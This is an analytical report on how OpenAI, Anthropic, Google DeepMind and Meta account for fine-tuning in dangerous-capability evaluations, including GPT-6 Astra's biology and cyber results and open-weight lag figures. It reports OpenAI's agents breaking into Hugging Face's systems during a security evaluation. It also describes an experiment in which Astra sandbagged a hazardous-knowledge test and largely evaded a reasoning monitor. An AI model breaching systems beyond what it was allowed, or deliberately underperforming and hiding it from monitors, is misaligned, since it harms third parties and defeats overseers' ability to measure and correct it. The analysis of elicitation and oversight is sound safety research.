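Fine-tuning can also lead OpenAI to assess a model again. Version 2 lists "enabling finetuning", alongside releasing a model's weights, as a change that can bring an existing model back under the framework if it makes the earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI decides whether it does. The GPT-5 training that OpenAI offered through Agent RFT, and that Microsoft sells on Foundry, is the kind of change this rule describes. But OpenAI promises to publish results only for major deployments, so it could decide, without announcing it, that a new fine-tuning service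 needs no new assessment.

A footnote makes an exception for weaker models. If OpenAI has found a model to be below the High threshold, versions it fine-tunes, distils or compresses from that model ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in ability. DeepSWE's 19-point gain over Qwen3-32B suggests that such increases aren't rare when training targets one kind of task, though most fine-tuning is far less intensive.

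OpenAI treats theft differently, requiring stronger security for a model that reaches High, including during development. It doesn't promise to test what a thief could do by training stolen weights. OpenAI therefore tests a closed model for what people can do with the access it gives them, and relies on security measures to prevent any other access.

### Revisions after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. In August, OpenAI said it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* links the decision to OpenAI's finding that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the level above High. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds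 that OpenAI had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning meant for deployment and was holding back its largest planned training run.

OpenAI's first measures covered monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The Next Web reports that the new monitoring follows a model token by token, adds about 20% to computing costs and is required for the most capable training runs. These measures are meant to stop a model from doing damage while OpenAI trains and tests it. They have little to do with elicitation, and don't change how much effort testers put into finding out what the model can do.

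OpenAI still defined Critical cybersecurity almost word for word as version 2 does when it released Astra on 3 September. The rewrite may treat fine-tuned versions differently, but OpenAI assessed Astra under the old definition.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI says it tried different prompts and harnesses where relevant. It reports no test of a version trained for a dangerous task, and warns that "additional prompting or fine-tuning", among other things, could bring out more capability than its tests found.

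The tests for High in biology used a model that refuses some requests, so OpenAI detected the refusals and counted each one as a correct answer.

| Test | Astra's score | With refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
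| Errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The correction matters most on the test of laboratory know-how, which has 60 questions. Astra got about 38 right and fully or partly refused to answer about 16. It scores well below the threshold if refusals count as failures, but above it if they count as correct answers or are left out. Leaving them out gives a score of about 38 out of 44, or 86%.

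OpenAI calls the corrected scores a conservative upper bound. That is reasonable for refusals, because a helpful-only model would probably get some of those 16 questions wrong. But the correction doesn't account for the questions Astra tried and got wrong, and training in biology might have taught it to answer some of them. On ProtocolQA, Astra was still about nine questions short of the threshold after the correction. OpenAI gave gpt-oss-120b extra training on faulty protocols for this test but reports no such training for Astra. A higher score would not have changed Astra's rating, since OpenAI treats it as High anyway.

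The rating could still rise to the next level, Critical. A model is Critical in biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. OpenAI now uses four biological design tests to assess this, and reports results from a helpful-only version of Astra on the three that are new.

| Test | Astra | Helpful-only Astra | OpenAI's threshold |
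|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble properly | 0.528 | Not given separately | 0.600 |
| Predicting how changes affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Predicting which bat coronaviruses can enter which cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predicting mutations in a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The helpful-only version, with refusals removed, did slightly better on two tests and slightly worse on one, so refusals weren't what kept Astra below the thresholds. All the scores fell short, but by very different amounts. The closest was on the virus-shell test, where the model gets 5,000 measured examples, a Python environment and web search, and must rank 1,100 new variants. It can therefore fit a statistical model to the data during the test, which makes up for some of the training it hasn't had. OpenAI calls its thresholds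 preliminary and says setting them was difficult. For the three new tests, it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

In Astra's system card, OpenAI doesn't say which version of the model it ran on the cybersecurity benchmarks. It has used versions with weakened refusals for such tests before. In its account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said that the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had "reduced cyber refusals". It may well have tested Astra in the same way.

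For the hardest security tests, OpenAI used a much stronger harness than it had for gpt-oss-120b. Its experts gave Astra the company's Codex agent at its highest setting, with up to 64 subagents and web access, and let it work for many hours without advice. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a test version of a browser, which experts then found lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to break into the official version. It also took over an operating system within 12 hours. Since Astra reached the highest level this way, fine-tuning could not have raised its rating, though it might have shown how much more capable a specialised version could be.

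Self-improvement is the other area where a low estimate could affect the rating. Astra solved 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research, below the company's threshold for High. OpenAI doesn't state in this section which version it tested, either. Another test measures how well Astra can fine-tune small open-weight models in five hours on a single GPU, but OpenAI reports no attempt to fine-tune Astra itself for research work.

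OpenAI also tested whether Astra could hide its abilities. Researchers told it to do badly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra doing this secretly. Astra was following instructions in these experiments, so they don't show how likely it is to hide its abilities without being told to.

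Under Version 2, if a model holds back in tests, OpenAI should either use an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's capability. Counting refusals as correct doesn't meet this requirement, because a model that holds back gives wrong answers instead of refusing. Fine-tuning might overcome the problem, as it often did in the password experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, though it could work less well on a model that resists training.

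### Anthropic's policy and tests

An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from 2024, also covered fine-tuning, but in softer terms. Testers had to assume that attackers might steal the weights, and had to use models without the safety training that could hide dangerous abilities. They also had to consider how much a realistic attacker could gain from harnesses, fine-tuning and expert prompting. At a minimum, Anthropic would fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. That minimum is less than OpenAI promised in 2023, because none of the training has to be about a dangerous subject. But Anthropic took account of theft, which OpenAI leaves to its security measures.

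The same policy accounted for progress after a model's release. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025, it explained that it had to repeat its full evaluation once a model was notably more capable than the last one fully evaluated. That could mean at least four times as much effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Under the second condition, improvements in training were a reason for new tests even when the underlying model stayed the same.

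Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's evaluations, version 3 puts less weight on whether a model crosses a fixed threshold and more on an overall judgement of risk. Anthropic explains that judgement in regular Risk Reports covering all its models. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists later changes to the policy, including new thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. In an overall judgement, Anthropic can consider what attackers might achieve by fine-tuning, but it also has more freedom to decide how far to test for this.

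In practice, Anthropic relies heavily on helpful-only models. For Claude Opus 4.6, released early in 2026, it tested several helpful-only snapshots from different points in training, several snapshots with safety training, and the final release candidate. This guards against the possibility that safety training may have hidden a skill, which a test of the finished model alone could miss.

In one Anthropic test, a model plans and runs a simulated covert influence campaign. The released version of Claude Opus 5 refused to take part, so its score would not have measured its skill. Anthropic also ran a helpful-only version, which was far from being able to run such a campaign by itself. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the helpful-only version of that model did better than Opus 5's but slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1.

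For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic compares Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1, which it had already assessed. It treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known weapons but not new ones, because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the level for new weapons. Anthropic says these weaknesses limit how well the model can stand in for scarce human experts. The comparison is convincing for the two models as tested, but it doesn't show whether training either model in the subject would remove the weaknesses.

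The comparison model was tested with fewer safeguards than most customers see. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model sold in two forms. Fable has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos has more permissive ones. Anthropic assessed the risks on Mythos, so Fable's safeguards couldn't make the model look less capable than it is. Relaxing safeguards this way doesn't train the model to do anything new, and it isn't the same as making a helpful-only version.

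### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind has promised less about fine-tuning than OpenAI did in 2023. In the early 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google says it tries to give a model a suitable harness and "other augmentations" so that the tests cover the systems people are likely to build with it. These could include fine-tuning, but Google doesn't commit to it. In the first version, from 2024, Google instead aimed to test again after a sixfold increase in effective compute or three months of progress in fine-tuning. Like Anthropic's six-month rule, this schedule was based on the developer's own progress.

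Google treats stolen weights mainly as a security problem. Its framework recommends levels of protection for particular dangerous abilities, because a thief could remove any safeguards trained into the model. Google thus acknowledges that thieves can fine-tune the model, but it responds by making theft harder and doesn't promise to measure what they could achieve by doing so.

Meta's 2025 framework sets similar requirements for testers. Meta said it would prepare the version it tests to account for tools and harnesses an attacker might add, and would consider the attacker's money, computing power and access to laboratories. A company can use this approach to justify either including or omitting fine-tuning, depending on the attacker it has in mind, and Meta omitted it in its evaluation of Code World Model.

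### The versions that developers and outside testers used

The table lists the preparation reported for the main tests of Astra and for two tests of Opus 5.5. It also includes gpt-oss-120b for comparison, because that is the only model in the table whose weights are public.

| Model and test | Version tested | Harness or other allowance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, laboratory skills | One that refuses some requests | Refusals counted as correct |
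| GPT-6 Astra, three new tests of biological design | One that refuses some requests, and a helpful-only one | Data and software for the task |
| GPT-6 Astra, security benchmarks | Not stated | Up to five attempts on some tests |
| GPT-6 Astra, attacks on a browser and an operating system | Not stated | Codex with up to 64 subagents |
| GPT-6 Astra, self-improvement | Not stated | Tools and GPUs for some tasks |
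| GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio's biology tests | Pre-release and helpful-only checkpoints | OpenAI's safeguard classifiers switched off |
| Claude Opus 5.5, influence campaigns | Helpful-only | A simulated campaign |
| Claude Opus 5.5, METR's tests of AI research | Pre-release access through the API | Five tasks |
| gpt-oss-120b, biology and security | Trained separately for each area | Web browsing and security tools |

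Only the last row contains a model that its developer trained for the dangerous work. For Astra, domain-specific fine-tuning counts as "not reported", because OpenAI doesn't say that it decided against it. The entries marked "not stated" mean that OpenAI doesn't say whether it ran even a helpful-only model. The company could easily disclose this, and it would help readers interpret the scores.

### The EU's Code of Practice

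European rules come closer to OpenAI's original promise. The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary but gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which requires evaluations of the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Signatories to the Code promise to elicit a model's abilities with methods that are at least state of the art, so that they don't underestimate the model or let it deceive its testers. The Code lists fine-tuning as one such method, along with better harnesses, tools and prompts, and more computing during the test, but doesn't require fine-tuning in every case. Developers must at least match what realistic attackers could do, and must test the model under the conditions of its expected use. If outsiders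 can't fine-tune a model, its developer can argue that realistic attackers couldn't either, much as OpenAI matches its tests to expected access. That argument is harder to make if attackers might steal the weights.

The Code also asks developers to include a safety margin when they decide how much risk to accept. The margin has to allow for tests that may not have brought out enough of a model's ability, and for improvements after the assessment. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. A developer could follow it by fine-tuning the model, lowering the score at which it adds safeguards, or both.

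Signatories send their detailed report on a model to the EU's AI Office. They have to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to deal with the risk. OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore have described tests of fine-tuned models to the AI Office without mentioning them in a system card.

OpenAI covers duties of this kind in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which sets risk levels for cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code requires every signatory to assess these same four risks. The Preparedness Framework no longer covers persuasion, so OpenAI may have to test abilities for Europe that its own policy leaves out.

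### What outside evaluators can do with a model

Outside evaluators can check how much fine-tuning adds only if the developer lets them train the model, which early evaluators could not do. When the organisation that became METR tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023, OpenAI reported that the testers could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version. The conclusion that GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources therefore applied to a model without training for that task, as OpenAI said at the time.

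METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's API for only 10 business days, using five tasks that included a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. That is enough time to try different prompts and harnesses, but it would be very little for collecting data and training a model of this size, even with permission. The EU Code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations.

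The limits matter less for METR's question of whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, because employees there would mostly use the model as it is. METR calls its evaluation preliminary and says it wasn't meant to check whether the model had crossed a threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the text.

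Access to Astra varied between evaluators, and OpenAI doesn't report that either SecureBio or Irregular, a security company, fine-tuned the model. SecureBio received helpful-only checkpoints, and OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. In one test, agents had to reproduce biological AI models from published papers. The helpful-only version of Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular ran Astra in closed environments without internet access. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, but didn't successfully attack any fully hardened target.

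The UK AI Security Institute had the narrower task of judging whether people could monitor Astra by reading its reasoning. It ran four tests without tools but couldn't complete the ones that involved an agent. The API it used often failed to return summaries of the model's reasoning, and up to 80% were missing on long simulated attacks. OpenAI doesn't mention giving the institute fine-tuning access for this work. The institute also does testing that it doesn't publish, so it may have had wider access to Astra than this.

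At least some outside evaluators can therefore get helpful-only access, but there are no reports of any being allowed to train a leading closed model. A developer could allow this without handing over the weights. OpenAI has run training jobs for customers on its own machines, using the customers' tasks and graders, and could do the same for an evaluator. It would have to turn off the screening that rejects harmful training data and keep the resulting model secure. The evaluator would also need enough time and money for a serious attempt.

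## Whether a pre-release evaluation can leave fine-tuning out

Developers of closed models hardly ever report training a model for dangerous work before they release it. The case for skipping that step has four premises:

- Outsiders can't train the model.
- The developer's own training has already taken most of the gain that fine-tuning could bring.
- A safety margin covers the gain that remains.
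- A newer model will soon overtake any version that outsiders tune.

The developer needs the other three premises only if somebody else can train the model. In that case, it has to argue that the remaining gain from fine-tuning is small enough for its margin. If the premise about newer models holds, a tuned version would make a difference only for a limited time.

### Outsiders cannot train the model

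METR's elicitation guidelines partly support this premise. Under them, fine-tuning is not a concern if the developer has strong guarantees against weight theft. Evaluators must still allow for clever prompts and tools, because users of a popular model will try many of them. GPT-6 Astra fits this description fairly well, since no public service lets customers train it.

The most serious objection to leaving fine-tuning out is that someone could steal the weights and train them with any method and any data. A group able to break into a leading AI company probably has a government or a lot of money behind it, so it is more likely than most to have the GPUs, graded tasks and experienced people needed to run reinforcement learning on a leading model. This weakens the reply a developer could make, that few groups could manage both the theft and the training. Good security makes theft less likely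 but doesn't reduce the harm a thief could do, and only a test of a fine-tuned version would measure that harm.

The developer may also open fine-tuning access after release. McKay reported that OpenAI opened fine-tuning on o4-mini a month after releasing the model, and Microsoft's approved customers could fine-tune GPT-5 within ten months of its release. A developer can repeat the evaluation before opening access, though under OpenAI's framework the company decides whether to do so.

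Selected partners may be able to fine-tune a model privately even when the public can't. OpenAI has offered to have its own experts and researchers help customers build custom models. A known partner is an unlikely attacker, and OpenAI can test the finished model because it holds the weights. However, a security company might legitimately want a model that is much better at finding weaknesses in software, one of the abilities the original evaluation measured. The untuned model's rating wouldn't apply to that version.

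### The developer has already taken most of the gain

In METR's (2024) GPT-4 experiment, OpenAI's post-training added about three times as many points as METR's own later work. OpenAI's security training of gpt-oss-120b also brought little improvement. Tessl reported that OpenAI made a similar argument to its customers when it began closing its fine-tuning service.

However, developers train mainly for what many customers want, which leaves out some uses. In the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, one customer said that prompts and document search had not been enough to give a fictional character a consistent personality. Developers may likewise neglect dangerous skills, or may have tried to suppress them by training the model to refuse or filtering the pretraining data.

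Testing a helpful-only model avoids refusals, but it doesn't restore knowledge the developer filtered out or develop skills the model has had little chance to practise. A developer could answer that many dangerous skills overlap with commercial ones. Finding an exploitable bug, for example, takes much the same ability as fixing it, so heavy training in programming should already have brought out most of the model's ability to attack software.

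Kimi K3 is a counterexample. It was already one of the strongest open-weight programming models, but Cognition's second round of training still brought large gains in security, so Moonshot had probably left considerable room for improvement.

Developers have better evidence on this than outsiders do, because they can see whether the model's scores on security or biology tasks had levelled off when training stopped. If scores in a field were still rising, the premise is probably false there. Scores that had levelled off would support it, but only for the tasks and methods the developer used.

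### A safety margin covers the rest

METR (2024) proposed an example protocol for testing autonomous agents that allows for later improvements to the agents. The evaluator first does a reasonable amount of elicitation, including fine-tuning, and combines the results into one score. The developer then raises the score to account for what could happen after the decision it is about to make, and compares the adjusted score with a threshold for extra precautions. The size of the adjustment depends on the decision. For example, a developer that plans to publish the weights has to allow for further fine-tuning by other people.

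METR's score is based on how long tasks take people. It sorts tasks into seven levels, numbered from 0 to 6, where a task at level n takes a person between 4ⁿ and 4ⁿ⁺¹ minutes. The easiest tasks take a few minutes and the hardest take more than a week of full-time work. The evaluator adds up the average success rates at the seven levels to get a total L and converts it into a horizon in hours:

H = 4ᴸ / 60

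In an invented example, a model succeeds on 100%, 95%, 85%, 60%, 30%, 5% and 0% of the tasks at the seven levels, and its developer has promised stronger security for any model with a horizon of 8 hours or more. L is 3.75, so the horizon is about 3 hours and the model seems well below the threshold.

An average gain of g percentage points across the seven levels adds 7g/100 to L. The table applies two gains from earlier experiments on other sets of tasks, so it only gives a sense of scale.

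| Margin for later improvement | L | Horizon | Below 8 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75 | 3.0 hours | Yes |
| 8 points, as in METR's work on GPT-4 | 4.31 | 6.6 hours | Yes |
| 18 points, as in Chen's training of Codev for Terminal-Bench | 5.01 | 17.3 hours | No |

The developer's decision depends on which margin it picks. The larger one may be too large here, because the model has already mastered the short tasks and would have to make all its gains on long ones. But the smaller one isn't clearly safe. METR wants a developer that relies on being below a threshold to be confident of it, and gives 95% as an example. If the upper end of the 95% interval for L were 3.95, adding the 8-point margin would give a horizon of 8.7 hours. The developer would then have to run the tasks again to narrow the interval, or treat the model as over the threshold.

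METR recommended no specific thresholds because it didn't think it could defend any. It offered only a very cautious rule that a model with a horizon under one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold increase in effective compute. That rule doesn't help with today's leading models, which can do much longer tasks.

The evidence for choosing a margin is also thin. METR's *Resources* describes its GPT-4 measurements as a basis for "very approximate estimates" of what more elicitation would achieve. Eli and Joel consider forecasting improvements as compute-equivalent gains in an early draft that they say contains a lot of guesswork. A compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. If fine-tuning helped as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, a developer could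 use its scaling curves to estimate how capable the tuned model would be. The factor could be very different in biology and in programming, so one number for the whole model might be misleading.

No major developer seems to publish both a numerical margin for later fine-tuning and the evidence for it. In its 2024 framework, Google promised early-warning tests with an adequate safety buffer but didn't give a size. Rules that require new tests after three or six months of progress imply a margin, since the previous result has to hold until the next test, but they don't specify how much improvement the developer expects in that time. OpenAI does publish its calculation when it counts Astra's refusals as correct answers, but that allowance covers only refusals.

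Publishing the margin as a number would let other people check it later. METR asks evaluators to declare that their margin is sufficient, and suggests testing that claim afterwards by having another team try to beat the original score or by comparing the forecast with what agents achieve. Cognition's second tuned version of Kimi K3 scored 44 points higher on ExploitBench than its first, less than three months later. A developer that had based its margin on the first version could easily have set it far too low.

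### A newer model will soon overtake a tuned one

When companies have tuned open-weight models for programming, a newer untuned model has usually overtaken theirs within months. If attackers can switch to that newer model, the tuned one soon adds little to what they can do. This reasoning matters most for open-weight models, since anyone can tune them. Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed models.

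| Measured by | What the tests covered | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | The best available on each day | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short security tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Security | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

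The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of ability. For each day from January to late May 2026, it found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model has to score higher outright. The average gap in ability was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI thinks the true lag may be longer, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models.

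The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested security skills separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The later figure of 6 to 7 months in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* comes from a different set of tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

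The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker in security than the strongest closed American models, though it judged it probably the most capable open-weight model in that area at its release. The two institutes later tested Kimi K3 together, and The Decoder reported that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

All of these figures describe open-weight models that outsiders had not trained for the tests. AISI says it made no special effort to improve their performance and so probably underestimated them slightly. Task-specific fine-tuning could shorten the lag. In the joint test of Kimi K3, the leading American models averaged about 76% on ExploitBench. Cognition later reported 80% for SWE-2.1, its tuned version of Kimi K3. The tuned model seems to have caught up with closed models that had been far ahead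 of the original, though the two tests may have used different settings. By then, the best closed model in Cognition's comparison had reached 91%.

A model fine-tuned for a narrow field can also stay ahead of newer models in that field. On ExploitGym, SWE-2.1 did better than the newer but untuned Kimi K3.1. An attacker whose fine-tuning recipe works on one model can reuse it on the next, as Cognition does with its own.

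An open-weight model is also no less dangerous after stronger models overtake it. Nobody can recall its published weights, whereas a developer can switch off an old closed model. An attacker may also prefer a weaker open model to a stronger closed one, because developers of closed models can monitor and ban users. Kimi K3 helped with exploits without refusing, and AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. AISI put the cost of a long attempt on a simulated network at about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts for the price of one. The extra attempts help if the model succeeds rarely, but not if there is a step it can never complete.

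Epoch AI also reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Better closed models existed at the time, but that did not protect users still waiting for the update.

The lag figures also matter to closed developers. If open-weight models reach a closed model's level in four to seven months, anyone can then fine-tune a model of about that ability. AISI treats the interval as time for defenders to prepare. A closed developer could tell defenders roughly what to prepare for by testing a fine-tuned version of its own model, even if no outsider ever trains that model.

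### Three kinds of release

How much of the argument holds depends on how the developer releases the model.

| Premise | Closed model, no fine-tuning | Closed model with a fine-tuning service | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can't train it | Holds unless someone steals the weights or the developer opens access | Fails, though the provider can screen data and stop jobs | Fails |
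| The developer has taken most of the gain | Varies by field | Varies by field | Varies by field |
| A safety margin covers the rest | Possible, if the margin lasts until the next test | Possible, if the developer measures what its service can add | Hard to show, because the margin has to cover all future methods |
| A newer model will overtake it | Usually holds, and the developer can retire the old model | Usually holds, and the provider can retire tuned versions too | Often holds, but the old model remains available |

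If a closed model has no fine-tuning service, its developer can reasonably leave task-specific training out when assessing misuse by ordinary customers. The developer should still test a helpful-only model with a strong harness. It needs to assess theft separately, because a thief could fine-tune the model. If the helpful-only score is far below the threshold, a generous margin for further training may be enough. If the score is close to the threshold, the developer needs to train the model for the task or assume that a thief could train it past the threshold.

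AI self-improvement is an exception even for closed models. The developer's own staff are the people most likely to use a model to speed up AI research, and they can fine-tune it whenever they like. METR's guidelines list changes by employees as one reason to measure more than the finished model's performance. A rating below High in self-improvement is therefore hard to defend if the developer has tested only the general version, as may be the case with Astra.

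A developer that offers a fine-tuning service has to consider what customers could train. It can test this by submitting dangerous training jobs to its own service, once with data screening on and once with it off. Comparing the results would show how much the screening reduces the risk. This test would be relevant to GPT-5 on Foundry, because approved customers can train the model there even though they never receive the weights.

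A developer of an open-weight model can't rely on controlling access, and its safety margin would have to cover training methods that nobody has invented yet. The developer therefore needs a worst-case test, at least if the model is close to the best that people can already download. A much weaker model may be an exception, as Meta argued for Muse Glimmer, but only if it isn't unusually easy to train for one dangerous task.

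### The cost of testing, and cheaper substitutes

METR designed its whole protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. That budget is large for a university group but small compared with the cost of training a leading model. METR says its elicitation method takes a lot of labour, mainly because people have to find and correct the model's failures.

A large developer already has the GPUs and software for reinforcement learning, but it may lack good training tasks in dangerous fields and experts who can grade the work. Once it has them, it can reuse them on later models, so the first test should cost much more than later tests. Time may be a bigger obstacle for a company that releases a new model every few weeks.

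The developer could train a smaller model from the same family and assume that the large one would gain as much. This is cheap, as DeepSWE's final run on a 32-billion-weight model suggests, but the assumption can be wrong in either direction. The small model may gain more because it has more simple failures to correct, or less if it succeeds too rarely for reinforcement learning to work on a task that the large model could learn. Training two or three sizes would show whether the gain rises or falls with size.

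Supervised fine-tuning on a few hundred demonstrations is another inexpensive check. In the password experiments, it often restored a hidden skill. It is less likely to teach a skill the model never had, so a small gain wouldn't rule out a larger one from reinforcement learning.

A developer can also save the expensive full evaluation for models that might need it. METR hopes for cheaper tests with a known relationship to the full evaluation, so that developers can keep the latter for the most important decisions. For example, a developer might train the model for the dangerous task only if the helpful-only version scores within 20 points of the threshold. The developer should choose that figure and design the full evaluation before seeing any results. METR warns that developers will be under pressure to build new tests that give the answer they want, and will have plenty of opportunity.

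Finally, the developer can run the full test periodically and use the measured gain as the margin for the models in between. The margin is then based on recent evidence from a similar model. But the developer has to repeat the test often enough to keep up with changes in training methods. Cognition's first results on Kimi K3, for example, were out of date within three months.
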